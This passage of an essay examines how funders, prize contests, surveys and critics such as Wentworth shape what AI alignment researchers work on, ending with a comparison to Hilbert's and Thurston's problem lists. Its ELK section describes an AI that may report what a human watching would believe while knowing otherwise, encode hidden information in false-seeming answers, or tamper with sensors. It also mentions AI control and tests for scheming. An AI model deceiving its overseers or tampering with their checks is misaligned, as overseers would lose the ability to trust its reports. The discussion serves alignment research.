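Tractable problems may not be the only reason some lists became more popular. Those lists also had support from company laboratories, free code, courses that taught the necessary skills, and language models that anyone could download and study. MIRI's problems had little of this. They may also be harder, in which case the same support would have produced fewer results. A fairer test would be to give similar money and training to an agenda that lacks obvious experiments, and see how many researchers stay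 with it.

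## Problem lists with money attached

When a funder calls for proposals, it publishes a problem list with a budget. It names the areas it wants people to work on, decides who may apply, and pays for projects that fit. Researchers can ignore a list like Nanda's without losing funding, but if they ignore a call for proposals they may miss out on salaries and computing time.

The Alignment Project, a fund opened in July 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tied money closely to research topics. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants chose the priority area that best matched their project, described the problem in up to 500 words, and listed their five most relevant earlier outputs. Relevance came first among the five criteria for judging proposals. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to improve their proposals with a "research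 sponsor". Applicants could therefore move a project toward the funder's interests both when they picked a topic and when they revised the proposal.

### Twenty-one areas, eight favorites

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), it planned to spend about $40 million over five months on technical safety research. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million.

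The call named 21 research areas. Open Philanthropy starred eight as favorites and warned that three others faced a high bar. Half of the favorites involved attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, or defending them against such attacks. Interpretability and related work on transparency had seven areas, more than any other group, but only one star, which went to practical applications. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers working on finding concepts inside models to look beyond sparse autoencoders.

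The high bar covered more transparent model designs, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. Agent foundations was not named, so someone in that field would probably have had to apply under one of the last two headings and show that their results could plausibly transfer to language models.

Open Philanthropy said its research areas were biased toward those its evaluators knew and weren't a list of the most important directions, but some readers may still treat them as the most important ones. It also published a guide to the areas, with about a hundred example projects, which it hoped would help people getting started in alignment research. One commenter under Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) uses the call to help would-be researchers decide which experiments to try or which skills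 to learn, so a call can influence people who never apply.

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder spent $157 million on technical safety in 2025, up from $46 million the year before, and made over 200 grants. The funder credits the call with contributing to the increase, but its staff also grew, and some of the money went to established organizations that would have asked for support anyway.

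Mendel, a grantmaker there, spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals rather than judging the ones that arrive. Jason Gross, for example, asked him for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to start something ambitious in formal software verification, and they founded a company called Theorem. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant. This is a good example of money changing the scale of someone's plans, though Mendel chose the example to persuade people to apply for jobs on his team.

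### Sixty projects from over 800 applications

The Alignment Project's agenda covers AI control and alignment and groups its questions by academic discipline, from theoretical fields such as cryptography and game theory to experimental ones. UK AISI wrote that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. It also admitted that it had described some areas in more detail because its own teams or collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, concerned scalable oversight and debate between models.

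The fund received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, at most 7.5% of applications. The budget had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the average project received about £450,000.

One award went to a project by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who study how rules and information affect people's incentives and want to apply the same tools to AI systems. In another project, Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Few people doing this kind of work would have come through ARENA or MATS.

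It is less clear how long the support will last. When UK AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for a second round would open that summer. It now says in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. An economist could finish a project on a two-year grant, but building a whole laboratory around the topic would be risky. Myers's estimate of how much it takes to redirect established scientists suggests that many won't switch topics for a single grant.

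Two newer calls closed in October 2026. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offered grants, computing time and office space in San Francisco and Berlin, with priority for projects whose members would take part in person. Astralis Foundation planned to spend about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, on how countries other than the United States and China could help make AI safer. It also listed what it would not fund. The Astralis call is closer to a problem list than Foresight's, but it is about policy, so it won't do much to change technical alignment research.

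### Areas named and areas funded

An older call for proposals lets readers compare what a funder asked for with what it paid for. In late 2021, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI systems, and offered up to $1 million over two years. It had earlier shared a draft for comment, warning that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions before the final version. That version, which abergal posted as *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021), listed four research directions.

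The funder sorted the recipients by the same directions, and there are two versions of its list. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) gives a total of $14.5 million. Good Ventures' later page of the same name gives $16.6 million after a correction in May 2025. The table counts named recipients.

| Direction | Earlier list | Later list | On either list |
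|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Truthful and honest AI | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Other | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 24 | 28 |

All but two of the 28 listed recipients fit a direction that the funder had named. Both versions of the page say "recipients include", so there may have been others, and neither shows how much money went to each direction. The later version adds four academics and drops the four people whom the earlier one listed without an institution. Anyone who used only the later version would conclude that the call had supported no independent researchers.

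Three of the directions had eight recipients each, but measuring and forecasting risks had only two. This is the nearest thing in these records to a request that attracted few good applications. The lists don't show how many people applied in each direction, though, so the funder may equally have received many proposals and liked few of them. Some suitable researchers may also have applied under another direction.

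In 2024, 68% of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical safety grants went to a related area, evaluations and benchmarks, according to a LessWrong analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*. Open Philanthropy had opened a separate call for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023, which probably explains much of that share. AI models had also become much more capable in the meantime, so there was more to measure.

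The 2024 total depends on what one counts. Coefficient Giving puts it at $46 million and Mendel at $40 million, while Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million for alignment and oversight. By that narrow definition, the Alignment Project's original £15 million exceeded what the largest philanthropic funder had spent on the same kind of research in a year.

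Making a similar table for the Alignment Project would require knowing which priority area each applicant selected on the form. If the data included unsuccessful applications, UK AISI could tell which of its questions attracted no applicants and which attracted only weak proposals.

### A prize for getting models to report what they know

A funder can also pay for answers to a single question. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, published a report on "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of a camera, anyone watching the footage would think the diamond was safe, even though the AI may have information that it is gone. ELK is the problem of training the AI to base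 its answer to "Is the diamond still there?" on the information it has.

The obvious method is to reward correct answers in cases that people can check. But an AI could earn that reward either by reporting its own view or by predicting what a person watching the cameras would believe. Both give the same answers when the person is right, so nobody can tell from the training data which one the AI is doing. They differ only when the cameras mislead people, which is when an honest answer matters.

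In January 2022 ARC offered prizes for training strategies that might solve this. A strategy earned $5,000 if it survived all the counterexamples ARC had already described. The top prize of $50,000 was for a promising strategy that ARC hadn't considered, or one that it needed a new idea to defeat. Entrants didn't have to run experiments. The contest drew 197 proposals in about six weeks. Nobody won the top prize, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

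One popular idea was to reward the AI for giving answers that a second AI found useful, on the theory that only true information would help. ARC objected that the first AI could encode useful information in answers that were false when read as plain English.

Judging by the thirty-researcher example, people seem to avoid problems whose solutions are hard to recognize. ARC got around this by paying for strategies that forced it to find a new counterexample. Its staff could judge in an afternoon whether a strategy did so, even though nobody knew what a full solution would look like. ARC paid about $1,400 per proposal received. Its prizes went to attempts, unlike those whose effects Jin and colleagues measured, which went to finished work. To learn whether the contest changed anyone's research, someone would need to check how many entrants were still working on the problem a year later.

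ARC itself soon moved to related questions, such as how to detect that a model has produced a normal-looking output for an abnormal reason. Others took up ELK with experiments on language models. In December 2022, Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt published a way to look for a model's beliefs without telling it which statements are true. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. It gives a probability p⁺ that a statement is true and p⁻ that its negation is true, and training minimizes

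(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes the classifier if the two probabilities don't add up to one. The second penalizes probabilities near 50%, since otherwise the classifier could assign 50% to everything. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that many features other than truth also satisfy these conditions. For example, the classifier could learn what a character in the text believes. This was another form of ARC's original difficulty, and neither paper solved the worst-case version of the problem.

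Open Philanthropy's call, as well as the prize, may have influenced the 2022 paper. Klein was among the recipients of the call's grants for truthful and honest AI, and Steinhardt had helped write another of its sections. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, co-wrote both ARC's report and the call's section on human feedback. The prize and the call came from overlapping groups of people at nearly the same time, so their effects are very hard to separate.

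### New topics or new labels

A researcher who wants a grant can switch to a topic the funder names or describe existing work in the funder's terms. Either would increase the number of projects listed under that topic. Switching would also increase the amount of research on it, but redescribing existing work would do so only if the grant let the researcher do more of that work.

Some of the published awards went to projects that were clearly already under way. David Bau had studied the inner workings of neural networks for years before Open Philanthropy funded him under the category of interpretability. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, announced its plans for a safer kind of AI called Scientist AI in June 2025, the month before the Alignment Project opened. The Alignment Project's grant may have made that work larger or faster, but it can't be the reason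 LawZero chose it.

The physicist Eva Silverstein is a more ambiguous case. She and a colleague had already developed an optimizer, a method for adjusting a neural network during training, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. In the Alignment Project, she and Surya Ganguli will test whether this makes it easier to steer training toward safer models. The optimizer's use in alignment may be new. Ganguli also appears on Open Philanthropy's later list of recipients, under interpretability. He may have moved from one named area to another because funding was available, or he may have wide interests and apply for grants that suit them.

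Funders often believe their grants change what people work on. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that, without Mendel's dozens of grants, many of the capable people who received them would have worked on something other than AI safety. The colleague knows the applicants much better than outsiders do, but gives no comparison with those who were turned down. UK AISI asks applicants to its separate Challenge Fund, described in *Grants*, for research that would not happen without the money, so every applicant has a reason to say theirs qualifies. Some applicants to the Alignment Project asked whether they could reuse proposals that other UK AISI programs had rejected, so at least a few were considering projects they had not designed for that program.

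The Alignment Project already has much of the information needed to settle the question. Its application form records each applicant's five most relevant earlier outputs and the area they chose. For the 60 funded projects and the 41 that were shortlisted but not funded, UK AISI could compare those outputs with what the same people publish two or three years later. As with MATS's waitlisted applicants, the groups are small, so a difference of less than about 20 percentage points between the two groups in the share who moved toward their chosen area could easily be due to chance.

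Such a study shouldn't rely on the wording of abstracts, which is the easiest thing to change. If a team that used to write about "robustness" now writes about "alignment" but uses the same data and methods and cites the same papers, it has probably changed only the label. It would help to ask applicants what they had planned to do before they saw the call, as MATS did with its fellows, though their answers would rely on memory.

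The study should also include the students and assistants whom the grants pay for. A grant may barely change what a professor publishes but lead a doctoral student on the project to start a career in a subject she would not otherwise have chosen. Early-career mathematicians responded more to the Soviet arrivals than established ones did, so a call may have its largest effect on junior researchers.

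### A few large funders

Funders have some advantages in correcting the neglect of research areas. They can see proposals from the whole field, and they can pay for work that offers little prospect of a job at an AI company. UK AISI used this freedom to support economists and learning theorists. It judged neglect by its own opinion of what the community underrates, so it has corrected neglect only if that opinion is right.

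Funders also neglect areas, sometimes for practical reasons. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that his team had only three grant investigators, for more than $140 million in grants that year. If the team isn't funding something, he wrote, there is a good chance that nobody has had time to think about it or can tell good proposals from bad. A single hire can therefore change which areas the largest funder supports. Mendel's colleague believed that the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory without him, because he knew those fields.

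A critic commenting under the same post argued that most of the team lacked detailed models of the hardest parts of alignment. The critic suspected that the people who had such models were not very good at explaining them to those who favor experiments, and most conversations with the funder were requests for money anyway. But Coefficient Giving could reasonably answer that it has to choose between proposals, and that experiments give it more evidence to judge by. In its letter, it argues that better AI models have made experimental safety research more tractable.

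Most of the field's money comes from a few funders. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, including policy and other non-technical work, or roughly 72% of the bulletin's total. Its forecast for 2026 is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, about $350 million through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which would reduce Coefficient Giving's share to about 56%. A standard measure of concentration divides the square of the total by the sum of the squares of each funder's amount, giving the number of equally large funders that would be just as concentrated. That number rises from about 1.8 in 2025 to 2.7 in 2026. These are rough estimates, and some money may be counted twice when one funder gives to another.

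An unusual project's chance of funding depends more on the number of independent opinions than on the number of funders. Suppose three funders each reject four out of five good but unfamiliar projects. Such a project has a 49% chance of getting money from at least one of them if they judge independently, but only a 20% chance if all three follow the same adviser.

In practice, funders fall between these extremes. The Alignment Project's advisers include Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving supports. Redwood helped develop AI control, which is one of the Alignment Project's two main challenges, and tests of control methods were among Open Philanthropy's starred topics. Bengio is also an adviser and founded one of the project's grantees, although expert reviewers and a separate board assessed the full proposals. Coefficient Giving's technical team mentors a MATS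 stream whose fellows help shape its future calls. Coefficient Giving has funded MATS since 2019, when it was a few students' side project.

New funders don't always bring new donors. Lightcone Commons, announced in 2026, gets some of its first money from Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. It also uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method for choosing grants.

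Still, the two largest technical calls of 2025 had different lists. Open Philanthropy mostly asked for experiments on language models, while UK AISI gave much more space to theory from established academic disciplines. The seven advisers listed on the website of UK AISI's Alignment Project include two theoretical computer scientists and two people who study human cognition, so their backgrounds are more varied than those in the field's usual training programs. An economist with an idea about incentives for AI systems would have had a much better chance with UK AISI, but would now have to wait for its next academic program.

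The critic of Coefficient Giving suggested letting experienced researchers recommend grants part-time, since many of them don't want to leave research to become grantmakers. Manifund already works partly this way. According to the funder bulletin, it made 234 grants in 2025, totaling about $6 million. The average grant was around $26,000, which is enough for someone to try an unpopular idea for a few months but not enough to employ a team.

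## What alignment researchers say about their choices

John Wentworth (2024), who works on the theory of agents, thinks most of his colleagues choose easy problems over those that might decide whether humanity survives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares them to the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. His explanation of why researchers neglect the hardest problems starts from cases where a few months of funding lets someone try an unpopular idea, but can also be just long enough for them to give up on it.

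### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates who have just joined a fellowship or received a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem for which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes. She learns why it is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate between AI models and gets small but tangible results. He feels he is making progress, so he carries on, and his funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that Bob is producing work, but it is very hard to measure whether that work makes a catastrophe less likely.

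A field can drift toward easier problems without anyone intending it. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and that each year 40% of those on hard problems give up, compared with 20% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 11 people are left on hard problems and 26 on easy ones, so the hard problems' share has fallen to 30%. If the next newcomers choose topics by looking at who is publishing, they will start from that lower share.

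Wentworth acknowledges that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model. He takes it as given that they mostly aren't, and links to other posts for the arguments. He sees a similar selection inside AI companies, where an executive who wants to build powerful AI first will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory of safety best allows it.

His second explanation is about how a researcher thinks. Carol is reading about ELK when she notices its central difficulty, that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. If it did, people couldn't fix the problem by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether a solution could work without accurate sensors, doesn't see where to begin, and returns to an easier question.

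Wentworth calls this flinching and thinks the justifications come afterwards. Carol may add an assumption that removes the difficulty, say that partial progress is useful, or hope that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Most often, he thinks, she doesn't consider whether her work helps to align a superintelligence, because the people around her treat the work as useful.

His solution is to recruit different people. He believes most newcomers arrive through student groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good, and that these groups mainly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. In his view, starting to make progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people instead, and found no substitute for years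 of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a mostly separate community, so that people already in the field don't reward them for the same easy work.

### The replies

Wentworth seems to have been wrong about where newcomers come from, at least at MATS. A commenter writing from MATS's perspective replied that only about 20% of fellows in its last four or so programs were undergraduates. Applicants to its latest round came mostly through personal recommendations, posts on X and AI Safety Fundamentals courses, in that order, and student groups came sixth. This weakens his case for changing who gets recruited, but people with any background could drift toward easy problems as he describes.

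When LessWrong users reviewed the post about a year later, one defended the researchers' choices, arguing that much of what Wentworth criticizes is "correct prioritization by tractability". Wentworth and the reviewer could both be right. In the example of thirty researchers, each person chose sensibly, but too many ended up working on the more tractable problem.

Another commenter said that nearly all the alignment researchers they knew claimed to be working on the central problem, and that about 90% of them were doing work that looked useful for it. The commenter argued that these were smart people who cared about the outcome and would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help. The commenter also doubted that researchers flinch from difficulties, because the field respects people who point out new ones, such as sensor tampering. ARC's prize contest supports this to some extent,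 because it drew many proposals for handling sensor tampering. But Wentworth's claim is also about whether researchers keep going once they are stuck.

Several critics argued that hard problems become tractable through experiments. One thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting too long to work with real machine learning systems, since early theory relied on loose analogies and on assumptions such as unlimited computing power. A defender of theory answered that scientists in many fields study idealized cases to see what a model predicts, and that agent foundations researchers were the ones trying to drop some of these assumptions. Theorists also disagree about which parts of alignment are hard, so most of them must be at least partly mistaken, and one who refuses to be distracted may spend years on the wrong problem.

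Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on sparse language models, compared Wentworth to people who once dismissed neural networks as shallow tricks that missed the essence of language. Papers that now look important, including the one on GPT-2, were unpopular or got little attention when they came out. Wentworth replied that he expected most work in any field to be poor, and objected only that in alignment the poor work was the most successful. But he largely exempted interpretability, writing that it might be on track to deal with the core problems if there were about ten times as much time left as there seems to be. So his complaint differs from the worry that too many people work on interpretability, although both are about crowding.

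Some of Wentworth's allies disliked his tone. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had cited as a place where people could make progress on hard problems. Gietelink Oldenziel agreed that theory is neglected, but he called sparse autoencoders exciting and research on debate vitally important. He also thought that alarming demonstrations of AI behavior had probably influenced policy more than any conceptual essay. He worried that dismissing this work would antagonize people and make it harder to win support for agent foundations.

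Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought he had left out MIRI's history. She said MIRI had promoted agent foundations more than anyone, so when it more or less declared defeat, many people concluded that the whole approach was doomed. Its pessimism also put people off, since anyone who shared it had little reason to try. She also blamed MIRI for being insular, poorly organized and not interested enough in earlier research. If she is right, newcomers may have avoided agent foundations because its best-known supporters said it had failed, whether or not the problems were too hard.

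### Can the argument be checked?

If the story of Alice and Bob is right, fellows who work on agent foundations should win less follow-on funding, or leave the field sooner, than equally able fellows who work on evaluations. MATS has much of the data needed to test this, but few of its fellows work on agent foundations, so it would have to combine many cohorts. If the prediction held, it would show that funders reward visible progress. They could still be right to do so if visible progress is a good sign of eventual success.

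The account of flinching is much harder to test. Wentworth says that people who flinch can always find a rationalization, and will soon find another if someone argues them out of the first. A researcher therefore fits his account whether they give a careful reason for working on evaluations or no reason at all. He does mention one piece of evidence, from a workshop where people had to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You on the first attempt and apparently tended to assume something that made the level easier. But a puzzle has a known solution, so people can check whether the assumption was wrong. In alignment, anyone who accuses a researcher of flinching also has to decide which problems are the hard ones.

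Wentworth's claim about physicists could also be tested. If the physicists the Alignment Project funded, and other newcomers with similar training, moved toward mainstream topics as quickly as Bob, that would count against it. Someone would need to list the hard problems in advance, because otherwise the two sides could classify the same project differently.

Kosoy's explanation leads to a more definite prediction, that interest in agent foundations fell after MIRI's announcements in 2020 and 2024. There are too few conference papers on the topic to show whether it did. Fellowship application counts would be better evidence if programs published them by topic and year.

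### Which research looks promising

Wentworth guesses at other people's motives, but researchers can at least be asked what they think of the work. In spring 2024 the company AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. It recruited them by posting on LessWrong, so the response rate is unknown. It donated $40 for each eligible response, and the $3,720 total implies that only about 93 people were eligible. Around 60% of respondents had been in the field for less than two years, so the survey mostly reflects the views of newcomers.

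*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research directions and theoretical work as the least promising. Counts of papers and staff suggest that this ranking is close to how researchers are distributed across these areas. Researchers may choose areas they already find promising, or they may come to find an area promising after working on it.

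They also predicted one another's ratings accurately, so the field doesn't seem to be full of people who privately favor theory but wrongly believe that everyone else prefers interpretability. They did misjudge their colleagues' views on AGI. Most didn't expect it within five years but thought that most of their colleagues did.

Yet the same people generally thought that alignment research was not on track to succeed and that it left out many plausible approaches. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers like evaluations and interpretability because they can make "tangible, measurable, and prestigious" progress there in the short term. Wentworth argued something similar seven months later. But the survey didn't ask for reasons, so their explanation is a guess, and AE Studio itself pursues neglected approaches that it says would probably count as theory. The answers also fit a simpler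 explanation, that respondents thought every approach was likely to fail and gave the highest ratings to the ones that seemed least likely to fail.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, ran a more detailed survey between December 2024 and March 2025. The survey, reported in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), covered 105 technical areas, and respondents rated only those close to their own expertise. The institute invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on these areas, and 53 (about 10%) answered.

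Survey respondents rated each area from 1 to 5 on two statements. The first was that solving the area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). The second was that another $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying each area's two average scores.

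| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Rank of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 3 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 | 13 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 | 39 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 11.84 | 53 |
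| Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 10.96 | 59 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 10.86 | 60 |

This ranking matches what people work on less closely than the 2024 ranking did. Feature and circuit analysis, a central part of mechanistic interpretability, came 60th, just below embedded agency, although far more people work on feature and circuit analysis. The experts were much keener on checking whether interpretability methods work and on applying them. They also disagreed more about feature and circuit analysis than about almost any other area, and some rated it highly despite its low average.

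With so few answers, the exact ranks mean little. Only seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis, and if one of them had rated it one point higher, it would have ranked 56th instead of 60th. Different people rated different areas, so a low score may come from a stricter group of specialists. Because the answers were anonymous, O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check whether people favored their own topics.

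The survey defines tractability as measurable progress within two years, which favors the kind of work Wentworth thinks the field rewards too much. The importance scores don't depend on that definition, and experts still rated the theoretical topics well below tests for deception. ELK, which Alice couldn't solve, fits his description better, since eight experts rated it high on importance but a full point lower on tractability. Most of the areas with a gap that large were in security engineering, such as controlling access to models, which Wentworth doesn't discuss.

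Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) came closer to asking why researchers don't do work they value. For *Studying People to Study AI*, they surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of them mainly technical, and interviewed 17. They recruited mostly from a conference's attendees and partly through open calls on social media, so again there is no clear response rate. They asked about a method, research with human participants, rather than about topics. Respondents reported how often they used it, how much they would use it if they could, and how severely various obstacles had affected them.

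Researchers in every discipline valued such studies more than they conducted them. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). Concerns about publication (1.0) and careers (0.9) came near the bottom. Taken at face value, these ratings count against the idea that career pressure steers people toward quick, visible results.

But the answers about time may reflect career pressure. One interviewee told Bo et al. that a colleague running large studies with people wanted to go back to benchmarks, because a benchmark takes a few months "and then it's done". The interviewee estimated that computational work costs under $1,000 per paper, while another had abandoned a study that would have cost $300,000. A slow study is a problem mainly for someone who needs to publish soon, so a researcher could truthfully cite a lack of time when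 the underlying reason is her career.

### What led people to their topics

None of these surveys reports asking people what led them to their topics, whether a reading, a mentor, a problem list or a job. The alternatives that MATS fellows described reveal little about topics either. The remaining evidence is individual accounts, which can show that an influence exists but not how common it is.

In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, several people described mentors or institutions that discouraged research with human participants. One doctoral student, whose advisor cared mainly about benchmarks, planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis. Another student, in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies because she wanted colleagues to accept her as a theorist and feared they would dismiss such studies as women's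 work. Prestige pushed people in her group toward theory, while AE Studio suspects the opposite happens in alignment. The people who agreed to an interview were probably more interested in human research than most, so these conflicts may be less common among other researchers.

Some commenters under Wentworth's post said it matched their own experience. One junior researcher had spent too long trying to publish papers, and would have stopped sooner if short grants hadn't required visible progress. Another had tried several times to work on the hard problems alone and without funding, and burned out each time. A doctoral student in physics wanted to help but could think of nothing better than applying to MATS, and worried about working on an easy problem there. Others replied that a fellowship would expose the student to many arguments about what matters, even if the project was useless. These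 accounts support the idea that money and mentors steer people toward visible work, but people with such experiences also had the most reason to comment.

*What just happened?*, a 2026 essay by someone who joined OpenAI in 2021, says that many people in alignment wanted to "pull some lever that feels important" and favored arguments that justified doing so. For example, John Schulman worked on WebGPT, a system that let a language model browse the internet. He argued roughly that a model would be more honest if it could look things up, and this apparently persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. WebGPT became the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. According to the essay, people can nearly always find a possible future in which their preferred project helps, so asking whether research will have good consequences is a weak check on motivated reasoning.

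Wentworth's account predicts that people will avoid hard problems, while the essay's predicts that they will seek out powerful projects. Both could be true of the same person, since work on a leading company's newest model may be important, prestigious and easier to measure than theory. The essay also makes it seem less typical for researchers to be like Carol, who never asks how her work would help, which is the kind of flinching Wentworth considers most common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) does the same. It reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, a handful of whom thought that people in the field spend too much time on theories of how their research will reduce risk. The interviews were loosely structured, and the write-up cautions against relying heavily on them.

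Even researchers who try to be honest may not remember why they chose a topic. By the time anyone asks, they have usually spent years learning to defend it, and a good argument they read later can feel like their original reason. They may also have forgotten a course or a conversation that mattered, or give too much credit to a famous list. *What just happened?* describes how its author reread an old post related to the community's reluctance to criticize AI companies, and was dismayed to find that they had strongly downvoted it. The website had recorded the vote but not the reason for it, and the author now thinks they were afraid of alienating OpenAI.

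## Problem lists in mathematics

The oldest alignment list discussed so far dates from 2014. Mathematicians have published lists of open problems for much longer, so historians can compare the lists with what people later worked on. Mathematicians can also usually agree on whether someone has solved a problem, which alignment researchers often can't.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his day, presented ten open problems at a congress in Paris in August 1900 and soon published a list of 23. Even a partial solution to one of them has brought its author great prestige, according to *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900* (Grattan-Guinness, 2000). At the time, however, one mathematician who reported on the congress described "a rather desultory discussion" after the lecture, in which Giuseppe Peano said that his colleagues had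 already essentially solved the second problem.

Some of the problems had definite answers. The third was whether two pyramids of equal volume can always be cut into matching pieces, and Max Dehn showed that they can't. He did this before Hilbert's address had officially appeared in print, according to a Mathematical Association of America book review. The tenth was to find a procedure for deciding whether any polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. For the first problem, about the sizes of infinite sets, Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the usual axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute Hilbert's conjecture, and mathematicians still disagree about whether that counts as a solution. The eighth includes the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that stayed open until November 2026.

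Other entries could never have a definite answer. The 23rd is only a call for further development of the calculus of variations, the study of problems such as finding the surface with the smallest area. The fourth is about geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, and mathematicians usually consider it too vague to call solved or unsolved. Grattan-Guinness counts only 12 of the 23 entries as single problems. He counts six as containing two problems each and two as groups of problems, and he isn't sure the other three contain a problem.

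Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* argues that Hilbert's vaguer problems led to fruitful research, partly because mathematicians had to work out what the right questions were. His 23rd problem called for "further development" of the calculus of variations. A prize for that would make no sense, but the subject developed a great deal anyway.

Grattan-Guinness objects more to what Hilbert left out. Hilbert said in his introduction that the oldest problems in every branch of mathematics come from experience, yet only the sixth problem explicitly concerns applications. In it he asked for axioms of physics but didn't mention electromagnetism, which a colleague at his own university had surveyed the year before. The list has no real problem in numerical mathematics. It also largely omits the work of Italian geometers, perhaps because Hilbert had trouble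 reading Italian. Number theory and algebra, his main specialties, are much better represented. Grattan-Guinness doesn't blame him for omitting statistics and mathematical logic, which were not yet part of ordinary mathematics.

Hilbert soon moved beyond his own list. Between 1903 and 1910 he worked intensively on integral equations, which are closely tied to functional analysis, now a major branch of mathematics, which the list also omitted. The MAA review also mentions that he was restrained in suggesting the problems to his students. *The Sayings of the Fathers* quotes two eminent mathematicians who doubted the list's importance. Michael Atiyah thought Hilbert's own research had much more influence than the list, and Vladimir Arnold thought Henri Poincaré and Hermann Weyl did too.

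Fermat's Last Theorem, which Hilbert mentioned in his introduction but left off the list, is a rough comparison. It remained one of the most famous problems in mathematics until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so an already famous problem evidently didn't need to be listed. Hilbert's choice may have mattered more for obscure problems, but Grattan-Guinness says only that the list's glamour "may have distorted priorities somewhat".

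### Thurston's questions and the field he emptied

In 1982 William Thurston published 24 questions about three-dimensional spaces, and mathematicians have since answered nearly all of them. The most important was his geometrization conjecture, which says roughly that one can cut any such space into pieces that each have one of eight standard geometries. Grigori Perelman proved it in 2002 and 2003, and Ian Agol settled several of the other questions in 2012. Thurston also asked for computer programs, and Jeff Weeks wrote one that let people explore examples.

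Thurston's list of questions looks unusually successful, but he had already proved a large part of the geometrization conjecture and developed many of the methods that others would use. His questions described what remained of a program that was already attracting people, so it is hard to separate the effect of the list from that of the theory behind it. It is similarly hard to separate the effect of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" from that of its authors' own research.

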